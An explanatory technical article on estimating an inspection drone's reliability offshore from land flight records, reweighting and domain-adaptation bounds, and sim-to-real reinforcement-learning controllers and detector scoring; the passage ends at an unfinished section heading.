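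Even if someone had measured the probability of each hazard separately, multiplying them would not give the drone's failure rate, because the hazards occur together. Strong wind raises the waves, throws salt onto the lens, drains the battery and makes a deck landing harder, all at the same time. The outcome also depends on software thresholds and fallback rules that manufacturers rarely publish. An engineer can use the calculations to decide which conditions to test and which instruments to add, but she needs flight records to estimate how often the drone will fail.

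## What a flight record over land proves about the sea

Suppose the example drone has completed 3,000 flights over the city in two years without a serious fault, including 30 over the river. How much this record proves about offshore work depends on how many of those flights resemble the offshore ones.

### The rule of three

If a drone fails on a fraction q of its flights, and the outcome of one flight doesn't affect another, the chance of n flights in a row without a failure is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of q at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

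(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05

The solution is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 1/0.05 is almost exactly 3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication and might conclude that it never happened. Regulators who ask for failure-free flight hours rely on similar arithmetic.

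For all 3,000 flights, the bound is 0.1 percent. For the 30 flights over water, the rule gives 10 percent and the exact equation gives 9.5 percent. The second bound is looser because an unreliable drone can complete 30 flights by chance. A drone that fails on 5 percent of its river flights still has a 21 percent chance of completing 30 in a row.

Both figures are correct and come from the same log. The 0.1 percent applies to future work with the same mix of flights, 99 in 100 over land, so it is the wrong figure for an operator to quote for an offshore contract.

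### The premises behind the rule

IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, lists the conditions for a claim of this kind, which Bishop and Povyakalo (2016) summarise in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*. The tests must have the same distribution as real use, the runs must be independent, some mechanism must detect any failure, and there must be more than 100 tests with no failures, so the 30 river flights alone are too few.

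Bishop and Povyakalo wrote about nuclear protection systems. At the Sizewell B power station in England, testers ran 5,000 simulated demands on one such system to support a claim that it would fail at most once in 1,000 demands. Independence between demands is easy to defend there because the software normally resets to the same state after each reactor shutdown.

A drone also restarts between flights, but the weather carries over. If the operator made all 30 river flights on three calm days, and the weather largely determined whether they succeeded, the record is closer to three trials than to 30. Three clean trials give an upper bound of 63 percent on the failure rate. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) provides a theorem for checking how much confidence remains when the trials may not be independent.

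A bigger problem is that crews can miss failures. A drone with a good satellite fix can cross a river while its optical-flow reading is wrong by several metres per second, and the crew will log no failure. The 30 flights therefore provide evidence about flying over water with satellite positioning, but almost none about flying without it. Crews may also miss some of the visible failures. If they notice only half, the bound for river flights doubles to 19 percent. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) derives conservative bounds for a related case, in which the assessor is unsure which types of failure have occurred.

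The record must also cover a single, unchanged system. According to Electronic Design's *Testing Maps The Road To Confidence-From-Use*, the IEC 61508 table of failure-free hours assumes identical circumstances and no change of processor, even to one that runs the same instructions. Drone makers often update their software, so a strict reader would count only the flights since the last update. If there were 400 of them, the bound for city work would rise to 0.75 percent.

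### Reweighting old data

An analyst can correct for a change in the proportions of familiar conditions. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of an image classifier that recognises 95 percent of cats and 85 percent of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94 percent, and one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86 percent. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, so the accuracy there should be 90.7 percent. Either tester could have calculated this by weighting the result for each animal by its share in Germany.

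The general formula is

weight = share in the new environment ÷ share in the old data

If nine in ten offshore flights are over water, each river flight gets a weight of 0.90 ÷ 0.01 = 90, and each land flight gets about 0.1. This corrects the proportions, but the 30 river flights now carry 90 percent of the total weight. Statisticians measure the resulting loss of precision with an effective sample size, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, which here is 37 flights. A single failure over the river would have raised the estimated offshore failure rate from zero to 3 percent.

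Wiesbrock adds that each class should be narrow enough for the failure rate to be about the same throughout it. "Over water" is too broad, because a city river has small waves and visible banks and bridges, which give the drone's camera far more to track than it would have on the open sea. Wiesbrock concedes that engineers with realistic resources can hardly define such classes systematically, but argues that a rough model is better than none. In this case, a class for open water with no land in view would contain no flights.

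When a case found offshore is missing from the city data, the weighting formula divides by zero, but the software gives no warning because it calculates weights only for cases in the city data. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023) prove in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* that the reweighted error is then lower than the true error, as long as the missing cases contribute some error. Suppose 60 percent of offshore images show calm water, and the drone's detector misjudges 1 percent of them. The other 40 percent show sun glitter and breaking waves, which the city data lack, and the detector misjudges 20 percent of those. The true error is 8.6 percent, but reweighting gives 0.6 percent. If the analyst rescales the weights to add up to one, the result is 1 percent, which would be correct only if the detector handled glitter and breaking waves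 as well as calm water.

Fang and colleagues repair reweighting by adding labelled examples from the new environment. In a small artificial test, their training data covered two of four regions. Ordinary reweighting failed completely, but the repaired method performed well with one labelled example from each of the four regions. Sea images vary much more than the synthetic points in this test, so an operator would need more than four labelled examples.

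Sometimes it doesn't matter that a condition is missing from the flight record. *Mandoline* (Chen, Goel et al., 2021) describes a case in which one feature takes entirely new values but has no effect on performance, so an analyst can leave it out of the weights. Every offshore flight has a new longitude, for example, but that is no reason to discard the city record. Someone still has to decide which changes are irrelevant, and the city data can't show whether waves are among them, because the drone never flew over waves large enough to test this.

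### A bound for a changed mix of flights

Reweighting gives an estimate, but a safety case needs an upper limit. Bishop and Povyakalo derive one for a system that passed all its tests and now faces a different mix of demands:

bound = ln(1/α) × the largest value of pᵢ/nᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of class i in future use, nᵢ is the number of failure-free tests in that class, and α is 0.05 for 95 percent confidence, which makes the logarithm about 3. The formula assumes the worst case the tests allow, in which all the remaining risk is in the class with the fewest tests relative to its future use. For the offshore mix, that class is flight over water, and the bound is 3 × 0.9 ÷ 30, or 9 percent. The analyst would get the same result by keeping all 30 river flights and about three land flights, to match the offshore mix, and discarding the other 2,967.

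Bishop and Povyakalo work through a case that also has 3,000 tests, divided among five classes, with only six tests in the rarest. If real use has the same mix of classes as the tests, the bound is 0.1 percent. If the rarest class grows from 0.2 to 10.2 percent of use, the bound rises to 4.0 percent by an exact calculation and 5.1 percent by their simpler formula. An earlier formula by Ehrenberger gives only 0.2 percent, so a plausible method can be wrong by a factor of about 20. Adding 300 tests of the rare class, which increases total testing by a tenth, lowers the bound to 0.22 percent.

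An engineer can use this before a sea trial to work out how many flights the trial needs. The example drone needs 270 flights over water without a failure to claim a failure rate below 1 percent for the offshore mix, and 2,700 to claim a rate below 0.1 percent, as in the city.

The method assumes that the operator knows what share of future flights will fall in each class, and that a flight of a given class is as likely to fail in service as it was in testing. If river flights are safer than sea flights, the two need separate classes. Suppose 40 percent of the offshore flights will be over rough sea, where the drone has never flown. Reweighting would leave those flights out, but nothing in the record rules out a failure on every one of them, so the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 45 percent.

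| Planned work | 95 percent upper bound from the city record |
|---|---|
| The same city work | 0.1 percent |
| 90 percent over water like the river, 10 percent over land | 9 percent |
| All over water like the river | 10 percent |
| 40 percent over rough sea, 50 percent over water like the river, 10 percent over land | 45 percent |

### What unlabelled sea images can add

An operator can collect thousands of sea images cheaply from a boat or an existing drone. Labelling them takes longer, so it would be useful to know what the images alone can prove. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give a bound for a classifier that developers train in one environment, the source, and use in another, the target:

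target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + λ

The full theorem has a further term for sampling error, which shrinks as the operator collects more images.

The source error is the easiest part. If the detector gets 2 percent of city images wrong, this term is 0.02.

The divergence compares the two environments by how often models of the same type disagree in each. Half of it is the largest gap between the city and sea disagreement rates for any two such models. For example, two detectors might agree on nearly every city image but disagree on a third of sea images, in which case the city data could not show which to trust at sea. Measuring the divergence requires no labels, because it depends only on whether the models agree with each other. An engineer can approximate it by training another classifier to tell city images from sea images. The estimate of half the divergence ranges from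 0, if that classifier does no better than chance, to 1, if it is always right. Streets and open sea are easy to tell apart. If the classifier's error is 1 percent, half the divergence is about 0.98, and the bound on the detector's error reaches 100 percent before the engineer has added λ. The detector may still work well at sea, but the theorem can't guarantee it.

The last term, λ, is the sum of the best single model's error rates in the two environments. It is large when the correct answer for the same input differs between them, as it does for an optical-flow reading over land and over waves. If a certain reading always means the aircraft is moving over land, but only half the time over waves, the error rates for any fixed answer to that reading add up to at least 50 percent.

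Nobody can calculate λ from unlabelled images, because the sum includes an error rate at sea, and counting errors requires the correct answers. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows that no algorithm can avoid the problem. The paper constructs two possible target environments with the same labelled source data and the same unlabelled target data but opposite correct answers. Any learning method's error rates in the two add up to 100 percent, so it is wrong at least half the time in one of them. In a similar pair of cases, reweighting cuts the error from 100 percent to almost nothing in one and raises it from almost nothing to 100 percent in the other, and nobody can tell from the available data which case applies.

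These are worst cases. The real sea is not designed to defeat a detector, and physics can rule out many of the possibilities that the theorems allow. Still, a modest number of labelled sea images would be more informative than a large unlabelled collection. For optical flow, labels take almost no extra work to collect, because the satellite receiver provides the correct speed to compare with the sensor's whenever it has a good fix.

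### Reusing the evidence part by part

Engineers can reasonably respond to these bounds that most of the drone stays the same at sea, including the motors, the battery electronics and the code that keeps the aircraft level. If an average flight lasts 20 minutes, the city record contains 1,000 flight hours and 4,000 motor-hours without a failure, and it would be wasteful to ignore that evidence.

This has a formal basis. Bishop and Povyakalo show that their formula also works when the classes are components and the test counts are running times. *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) had already rescaled a software reliability bound according to how often each segment of code runs in the new use. *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2020) derives a system bound from failure-free tests of the system's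 parts, for cases where testing the complete system is impractical. A follow-up, *Optimising the reliability that can be claimed for a software-based system* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2022), finds the best way to divide a fixed number of tests among the parts.

Suppose the code that takes over when satellite signals fail ran 12 times in the 3,000 city flights, or once in 250, and the operator expects it to run once in 50 flights offshore. The bound on failures caused by this code then rises fivefold, from 0.1 to 0.5 percent per flight. The code that levels the aircraft runs equally often in both places, so its bound stays at 0.1 percent.

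Design reviews and bench tests also give engineers reasons for confidence that a flight count leaves out. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes a conservative way to include them. The assessor states a few beliefs, and the calculation starts from the most pessimistic assumptions that fit them. Suppose an engineer is 90 percent confident that her drone fails on at most one flight in 10,000 over water. If the flights are independent, 30 clean ones raise her confidence that the failure rate is below 1 percent from 90 to only 92 percent. Nearly all of that confidence comes from her original belief. If she formed that belief by watching the drone over land, the result depends mostly on her assumption that it will perform as well over water.

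Evidence about a part remains valid if the part's loads, condition and connections to the rest of the system stay the same. Wind can change the loads. Suppose the motors ran at high power for 20 of their 1,000 hours in the city and will do so 40 percent of the time offshore. The running-time formula then gives a bound of 0.06 failures per hour, or 2 percent per 20-minute flight, which is 20 times the city figure.

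Salt is harder to allow for because corrosion builds up. The chance of a motor failure on the 300th flight may be much higher than on the first, so 30 flights without a failure in a new aircraft are weak evidence about an old one. The city record includes no hours in salt air, so an operator can't rescale it to estimate this risk. The operator can limit the problem by replacing motors on a schedule, or measure it by running them in salt spray on a test bench.

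Software can fail without any change in load or condition. The optical-flow code runs as often over waves as over a car park, so a bound based on how often it runs stays the same, even though the speed it computes over waves is wrong.

Interactions between parts are easy to miss for a similar reason. PX4's check for a blocked range finder could pass a test over land, and the range finder could pass a test over a swell, without revealing that the check may reject good readings at sea. Changing settings for offshore flight adds more untested combinations. Five on-off settings have 32 possible combinations, and an operator who changes all five is using a different one from the one in the city record.

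The best-known failure of this kind was the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, in June 1996. Ariane 5 used an inertial reference unit that had worked reliably on Ariane 4. The new rocket gained horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, and a number in the unit's software became too large for the 16 bits reserved for it. The backup unit ran the same software and failed in the same way. About 40 seconds after launch, the rocket veered off course and broke up. The calculation that failed had no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off, and engineers could have found the fault on the ground by running the unit with simulated data from the new trajectory.

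## Experiments from simulation to real flight

Simulation can expose faults like the one in Ariane 5, and many drone developers also use it to train controllers, since a simulated crash damages no aircraft and a computer can run many flights at once. Their experiments with real aircraft test how well these controllers work despite the reality gap, and some show what makes them fail.

### Training a controller by trial and error

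In reinforcement learning, software controls a simulated drone, receives a numerical reward after each step and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more. The controller, called a policy, is usually a small neural network that takes in the drone's state and returns a command. Training increases its expected return:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ, slightly less than 1, gives earlier rewards more weight.

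Swift, a racing drone from the University of Zurich and Intel Labs, is a well-documented example. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that receives 31 numbers giving the drone's estimated position, velocity and orientation, the corners of the next gate, and the previous command. The network outputs a total thrust and three rotation rates, which a conventional controller converts into motor speeds. Training rewards progress towards the gate, keeping it in view and smooth commands, and deducts five points for a crash. With 100 simulated drones flying in parallel, 100 million training steps took 50 minutes on one workstation.

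Swift's training algorithm, proximal policy optimization, makes an action more likely if it led to a better return than expected, but limits how much each update can change the policy. With a common limit of 20 percent, raising an action's probability from 10 percent to more than 12 percent in one update does not further improve the training objective. This keeps a few lucky flights from ruining a policy that already works.

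Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy can score well in simulation by exploiting modelling errors. For example, if the simulated battery never weakens, the policy may learn to brake late because full thrust is always available. Crash penalties shape behaviour during training, but *A Review of Reinforcement Learning for Multirotor UAVs* (2026) points out that they do not necessarily prevent an unsafe command in flight.

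### Measuring what changes in real flight

Aljalbout and colleagues write the performance gap for a policy as

performance gap = |expected return in simulation − expected return in reality|

The reality gap between simulation and real flight is measured separately for dynamics and perception. The dynamics gap is the difference between the simulator's predicted next state and the real one, given the same starting state and command. The perception gap is the difference between simulated and real sensor readings in the same state. Both are averaged over situations that the real drone encountered, so a small gap over a test field does not show how accurate the simulator is over waves.

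*Quantifying the Sim-To-Real Gap in UAV Disturbance Rejection* (Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas, 2024) compared simulated and real flights of an octorotor (a drone with eight rotors) weighing about 10 kg. The drone kept its ordinary autopilot, but every half second a learned controller on a ground computer could adjust the requested velocity by up to 1 m/s along each horizontal axis to counter the wind. The team trained this controller in random simulated winds, then made five real flights in Massachusetts, four on an E-shaped route and one on a longer, more complex one. They estimated the wind by letting the drone drift at constant height, then repeated the flights in the simulator with similar wind.

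| Route | Flight | Mean deviation | Largest deviation | Time more than 2 m off course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-shaped | Simulated | 0.49 m | 2.00 m | 0% |
| E-shaped | Real | 1.18 m | 4.62 m | 15.9% |
| Longer | Simulated | 0.54 m | 2.04 m | 0.2% |
| Longer | Real | 1.29 m | 4.99 m | 20.7% |

The real drone strayed more than twice as far on average. It always stayed within 5 m of the route on either side, though on the longer route it came within about a centimetre of that limit.

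Much of the mismatch between simulated and real flights came from an autopilot setting. The simulated drone always faced the same way, while the real one turned its nose towards each waypoint, which a more detailed model of the air would not have fixed. Coursey and colleagues found the difference by comparing the distribution of each measurement in the two sets of flights. They also trained a neural network to compress and reconstruct simulated flight data. On real data, the network's errors were largest when the drone flew south, facing the opposite way from the simulated drone, and they fell sharply when the team left out the heading.

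The diagnosis is convincing, but the team could not fix the heading on the real drone to confirm it. All five flights also used the learned controller, so they do not show how well the autopilot would have done alone. The wind was roughly 1 m/s on the E-shaped route and 4 m/s on the longer one, well below what an offshore drone has to handle.

### Measuring the real drone

The most direct remedy is to measure the aircraft and put the results into the simulator. Kaufmann and colleagues fitted Swift's aerodynamic model to flights recorded by motion capture, which uses fixed cameras to track a drone accurately. They also modelled the battery's voltage and reproduced the low-level controller closely enough to predict individual motor commands to within 1 percent.

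Some measurements of a drone may need repeating after a crash or repair. The racing drone in *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026), from Delft University of Technology (TU Delft), had a flexible camera mount, so the camera's angle could change. To measure it again, the team flew the course with a cautious controller and then searched for the angles that best aligned the gates in the video with their known positions. After 40 trials, the result was within 1 degree of a conventional calibration.

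The example drone could recalibrate its camera in this way beside an offshore platform of known shape, but not over empty water. Its thrust and drag would also change as ice formed on the propellers or salt wore down the motors, and workshop measurements would not show these changes.

### Training across many possible drones

Domain randomization avoids relying on a single set of measurements. For each simulated flight, the software draws new values for quantities such as drag, motor delay and wind. Training then looks for the policy π with the best average result:

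maximize the average of J(π, ξ), with ξ drawn from p(ξ)

Here ξ is one set of values, p(ξ) determines how often each set appears, and J is the expected return. If the real drone behaves like one of the simulated ones, the policy has already trained on a similar one.

The policy must still control the drone without access to the actual values. It may tolerate the uncertainty, for instance by making gentle corrections that remain stable whether the motors respond quickly or slowly. If it retains recent commands and their effects, it may also identify the conditions. For example, a drone that produces 15 N of upward thrust and accelerates upwards at 0.2 m/s² must have a mass of about 1.5 kg, and the policy can adjust its thrust to suit that mass.

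A good average can hide a bad result in one condition, as it did for the city detector that rarely saw boats. If a policy crashes on 1 percent of simulated flights, and all the crashes happen in one of 20 equally common types of weather, the crash rate in that weather is 20 percent.

MonoRace provides good evidence that randomization can work in real flight. Its network commands the four motors directly, 500 times a second, without a conventional inner controller. For most of the networks, the team varied nearly every model parameter by 40 or 50 percent. Completion times in real flights closely matched the simulated averages. Crash rates were harder to predict because the simulator did not accurately model errors in the camera-based position estimate.

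On MonoRace's fastest lap, the drone finished even though measured forces and motor speeds sometimes differed from the basic model by more than 30 percent. Bahnam and colleagues used a 30 percent range for evaluation, but they had trained that network with most parameters varying by at least 45 percent, so the lap may have stayed largely within the training conditions. They, however, take it as evidence of robustness beyond the design limits.

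Greater reliability also came with lower speed. The team's most reliable network succeeded on 38 of 43 flights but took at least 23 seconds to complete the course, compared with 16.56 seconds for the fastest. The networks also had different reward settings, so randomization alone does not explain the difference. Saj, Vemuri and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning* that domain randomization makes policies overly conservative and poor at handling changing disturbances. For an inspection drone that rarely needs to fly at its limits, fewer crashes may justify some loss of speed.

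Training conditions can be varied without making the simulator more realistic. Huang (2026), in *Statistical Turbulence and High-Fidelity Disturbance Fields for Quadrotor Flight Control*, trained policies in five kinds of simulated wind, from still air to detailed turbulence computed with fluid dynamics, and tested each policy in all five. The policy trained with simple random gusts ranked first in every test, although the differences were small. A conventional controller, tuned once, did not crash. Huang concludes that robustness depends mainly on control authority, the force the drone can produce against the wind. The tests covered only hovering in simulation, not visual navigation or landing.

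### Learning the simulator's errors from real flights

Kaufmann and colleagues chose not to randomize Swift's physics. They flew the simulation-trained policy around the real track three times, for about 50 seconds in total, with motion capture supplying its position. They then compared the recordings with the simulator.

The errors in Swift's visual-inertial odometry varied randomly, so the team modelled them with Gaussian processes, a statistical method that can generate many plausible error histories from a few examples. The errors in predicted acceleration were largely repeatable, and the team estimated each one by averaging the errors from the five most similar recorded moments. They added both models to the simulator and trained the policy for another 20 million steps. A second round of flights and retraining made almost no difference.

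In a simulated comparison, Swift completed the course in every setting. Three alternatives, including a policy trained with domain randomization, could not finish a single lap once the physics or sensor errors differed from ideal conditions. Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge that the test was not entirely fair, because only Swift had data from the real track. When they gave the alternatives the same model of sensor errors, all three improved, but none completed the track reliably. The test shows how useful a short recording from the right place can be. Randomization can still work, though, since MonoRace later succeeded with it on a real course.

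Swift raced three human champions on an indoor track with seven gates and won 15 of 25 races. That is too few wins to rule out that Swift and the humans were evenly matched, although Swift also set the fastest time. Of its ten losses, four involved a collision with the opponent, four involved a collision with a gate, and two happened because it was slower.

Kaufmann and colleagues say that Swift's perception system can fail if the surroundings look different from how they did during training. A change in lighting could be enough. They suggest training the gate detector and the error model in more varied conditions.

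An offshore developer could build similar error models with an accurate satellite receiver instead of motion capture. The data would need to cover the conditions the drone will meet, because 50 seconds of recordings over a gentle swell contain no examples of low sun on a steep sea.

### Racing drones since Swift

In April 2025, the Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League (A2RL) gave later systems a harder test, because teams had to race with one forward-facing camera and an IMU in a hall without motion capture. MonoRace won the time trial and then a knockout tournament against three human champions. ESA (2025), whose laboratory had worked on the controller's predecessor, calls this the first time an autonomous drone beat human champions in an international competition. The results are better evidence of the drone's speed than of its reliability, because they list no finishing time for any of the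 three humans in their races against MonoRace, or for either drone in the final.

MonoRace reached 28 m/s, compared with about 22 m/s for Swift on a different track. Speeds varied widely between teams. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) describes another entry that won podium places but reached only 12 m/s in the time trial.

The MonoRace team trained its gate detector on 3,500 artificial images and 500 real ones so that the system would depend less on one hall's appearance. The artificial images showed gates in front of warehouses, car parks and empty halls, with varied colours and lighting. The system still needs rectangular gates at known positions to correct its position estimate, and open water has nothing equivalent.

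MonoRace's crashes show how sensor errors can make a capable controller fail. Hard turns and vibration pushed the accelerometer past its 16 g limit, and the false readings quickly corrupted the position estimate. One controller completed two of four flights with uncorrected readings. After the team replaced the false readings with predictions from a model of the drone, the same controller completed all three of its remaining flights. Seven flights is a very small sample, but the flight logs support this explanation.

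In another ten flights, electrical interference damaged between 8 and 75 percent of the camera images, and two flights ended in crashes. In one of the crashes, the drone flew more than 25 m without a valid image and passed through a gate before hitting the next. A well-designed estimator can therefore compensate for a short loss of vision, but a drone crossing open water may have to fly several kilometres without landmarks.

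A drone from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute set the fastest autonomous lap, 12.032 seconds, at the next A2RL championship in January 2026, according to ITWeb's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026). The South Korean pilot MinChan Kim then narrowly beat the institute's drone in a best-of-nine final. Kim won after the drone made a mistake, according to Dajani's *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (2026). The American defence company Anduril has planned another autonomous race, with a final in Ohio in November 2026, according to Blasting News' *Anduril lancia l'AI Grand Prix* (2026).

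### Making real sensor data resemble simulated data

A camera-based policy must also handle real images that look different from the simulator's. In a depth image, each pixel gives a distance. Simulated depth is perfect, but depth from a real stereo camera contains noise and gaps. *Learning Visual Navigation for Drones in Cluttered Environments* (Yu, 2026) describes Depth Transfer, a TU Delft method that changes how the drone processes real images without changing the policy.

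Yu first trains an encoder, a network that compresses each perfect depth image from simulation into a short list of numbers. Yu then trains a policy to avoid obstacles using those numbers, and adjusts the encoder until real stereo images produce numbers similar to those from simulated images. The policy can then use the real camera without further training. A reference generator produces movement commands that both the simulated and the real drone can follow, which reduces the gap between simulated and real dynamics.

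Depth Transfer substantially improved the performance of a policy moved from one simulator to another, and a real drone then used the method to avoid obstacles in dense forest. Adapting only the encoder takes less data than retraining the policy, and it preserves the flying behaviour learned in simulation. However, the encoder cannot recover distances that the camera did not capture, and stereo cameras perform poorly over water.

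Depth images leave out colour and texture, which matters more for some tasks than others. *Aerial Gym Simulator* (2025) reports that a policy trained for 142 minutes on simulated depth flew a real drone through a cluttered corridor at an average of 1.5 m/s, despite heavy noise in the images. In *GRaD-Nav* (2025), a policy had to find and fly through a gate, and giving it only depth images seriously reduced its success. The team trained their main policy on realistic colour images made by Gaussian splatting, which reconstructs a scene from photographs as a cloud of small coloured blobs. This works well for a room, but standard Gaussian splatting assumes a still scene, so a developer would need another way to reproduce moving waves.

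### Adjusting during flight

A policy can also correct itself during flight by comparing the drone's expected and actual motion. Saj and colleagues first trained a policy that received the exact disturbance forces from the simulator. They then replaced these values with estimates from a network that uses recent states and commands. A few seconds of real flight data were enough to calibrate the estimates. On a palm-sized Crazyflie drone, the controller followed its path accurately while carrying uneven and swinging loads.

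*RAPTOR* (2025) describes a single policy that can fly many different four-rotor drones (quadrotors), has a memory and adapts during flight. It kept a drone under control when the researchers aimed a strong fan at it, rested a tool on top or fitted four different propellers. The propeller test went beyond the training conditions, since every simulated drone had four matching rotors. An offshore drone with ice on one propeller would have a similar problem, although ice keeps building up.

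Adaptation works only within a limited range of conditions. *Efficient Domain-Adaptive Policy Learning via Kernel Representation with Application to Quadrotor Control* (2026) states that its method does not handle disturbances outside the range used in training. It also warns that a rapid change in conditions could make the controller temporarily unstable, though the researchers did not see this in their experiments. A drone leaving the shelter of a ship's superstructure could meet such a change within a second.

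These methods mainly correct errors in the drone's dynamics and may leave sensor errors untouched. In *Agile Fall Recovery for Quadrotors with Bidirectional Thrust via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a drone learned in simulation to right itself and return to a stable hover. It did so in real tests on several kinds of ground, with help from a low-level controller that compensated for part of the mismatch in dynamics. The largest remaining difference from simulation was how far the drone drifted. This difference appeared even over solid ground, and the researchers attribute it mainly to the optical-flow sensor, which can become highly unreliable in some real conditions.

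### Wind beyond the training range

*Wind-Aware Reinforcement Learning Control of a Small Quadrotor* (2026) tested a learned controller in winds stronger than those used in training. The researchers trained it in simulated winds of 3 to 12 m/s and then ran 90 simulated flights at 13, 14 and 15 m/s. The learned controller was more accurate than a conventional one on every flight, with an average error of 1.30 m compared with 5.19 m. Its largest error on any flight was 3.8 m.

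The conventional controller broke down because of a limit on tilt. A drone resists wind by leaning into it, and at constant height the available sideways force is

sideways force = weight × tan(tilt)

Drag grows with the square of the airspeed. When the wind rises from 12 to 15 m/s, the drag on a hovering drone increases by 56 percent, and a drone flying upwind has an even higher airspeed. Once drag exceeds the force available at the maximum tilt, the wind carries the drone away. This happened to the drone with the conventional controller on the upwind legs of a back-and-forth search pattern.

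The learned controller's relative advantage grew from 69 percent in winds of 13 m/s to 79 percent at 15 m/s, partly because the conventional controller was failing. The experiment did not establish the wind speed at which the learned controller would also fail, but it does show that a controller can work somewhat beyond its training range when the new condition is a stronger version of a familiar one.

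*Dynamics-Invariant Quadrotor Control using Scale-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a larger gap between training and test winds. Its controller handled winds of 10 m/s after training in winds of no more than 2 m/s. The drones in this test could produce thrust equal to 2.5 times their weight, so they could hold their height while pushing sideways with a force of up to 2.3 times their weight, if the software allowed enough tilt. A heavily loaded inspection drone with a strict tilt limit would have much less sideways force available, and further training could not increase it.

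### What a simulated sea would have to include

A developer who wants domain randomization to cover the sea has to vary more than the wind, and the simulator can vary only the effects it models.

| Part of the simulation | What to vary |
|---|---|
| Air | Average wind, gusts and turbulence behind a ship |
| Water | Wave height, length and direction, foam and currents |
| Sensors | Sun glint, salt on the lens, missing height readings and compass errors near steel |
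| Aircraft | Ice on the propellers, motor wear and battery capacity in the cold |
| Satellite signals | Sudden loss, false positions and return after a long drift |
| Landing place | Deck motion and the vessel's speed |

Varying ocean conditions independently in simulation would make storms too rare. Suppose the software draws six conditions separately, and a storm puts all six in the worst fifth of their ranges. Only one simulated flight in 15,625 would have that combination. Swift's 100 million training steps amount to about 67,000 full-length flights, so a training run of that size would include about four such storms. Independent draws would also produce many impossible scenes, such as a flat sea in a sustained gale. A developer should choose the weather first and then draw waves, spray and deck motion that fit it.

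Even after training on a well-chosen mixture, the drone can't determine whether optical flow comes from its own movement or from the waves. The accelerometers don't help, because they register no change in speed during either a steady drift or a hover. Air drag would distinguish the two only if the wind were known. The policy could at best learn to give the flow sensor less weight over water, and it would still need another way to measure speed.

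Training on a wider range of conditions reduces performance only slightly if one response suits them all, or if the drone can quickly identify which conditions apply. It reduces performance more when the best responses conflict and the drone can't tell the conditions apart. In that case, a better sensor may help more than a wider training range.

### From one real place to another

Most of these experiments go from a simulator to one test area that the developers already knew, such as a racing hall or a corridor. *Learning Agile, Vision-based Drone Flight* (2023), an important exception, describes a policy trained entirely in simulation that flew at 10 m/s through dense forests, over snow and among derailed trains and collapsed buildings. The researchers converted the camera images to depth, so the policy did not depend on the colour of trees or rubble. This is good evidence that one policy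 can work in several unfamiliar places when the same depth information is useful in all of them, but that information may be missing over open water.

To test the move from land to sea directly, researchers would fly the same drone with the same controller repeatedly over a field and over open water, on days with similar wind. They would withhold satellite positions from the controller but record them to measure its errors, and they would repeat both sets of flights in simulation. For the octorotor, Coursey and colleagues measured average deviations of about 0.5 m in simulation and 1.2 m over land, but the deviation over water is unknown.

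## Tests on recorded images

Researchers would have to fly a whole drone many times to compare its performance over land and over water. An object detector is easier to test. Once someone has recorded images at sea and labeled the objects in them, any developer can run a detector on those same images and count its mistakes.

### Training and scoring a detector

The example drone's detector returns labelled boxes, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. It learned from photographs in which people had drawn and labelled the correct boxes. After each batch of photographs, a training program measures how far the predicted boxes and labels are from the human ones and adjusts the detector's network slightly to reduce the error. Many developers start with a network already trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with 80 kinds of object, then train it further on images from their own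 task.

For the test, they use labelled images that the network has not trained on. A predicted box counts as correct if it has the right label and overlaps sufficiently with a human-drawn box. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area the two boxes share ÷ total area they cover

The scoring program then goes through the predictions from most to least confident. At each step it calculates precision, the share of predictions so far that are correct, and recall, the share of labelled objects found so far. Average precision (AP) is the mean precision as recall rises from 0 to 100 percent, with precision counted as zero at any recall the detector never reaches.

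Suppose a test contains four swimmers. The detector's most confident prediction is correct, the second is a false alarm, the third is correct, and the detector misses the other two swimmers. Precision is 100 percent when the detector finds the first swimmer and 67 percent when it finds the second, so AP is 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.67, or about 42 percent.

Mean average precision (mAP) is the average AP over all kinds of object. Researchers usually follow COCO and also average over ten IoU thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95. AP50, a more lenient score, uses only the 0.50 threshold.

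The stricter thresholds penalise small objects. A predicted box 100 pixels square that is 2 pixels too far to the right still has an IoU of 0.96 and passes all ten thresholds. With the same error, a box 8 pixels square has an IoU of 0.60 and passes only three, although a rescuer would find either box equally useful. *MOBDrone* (Cafarelli, Ciampi and colleagues, 2022) tested detectors on people who had supposedly fallen overboard, and regards AP50 as the more meaningful score for that task.

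### What changes in an image of the sea

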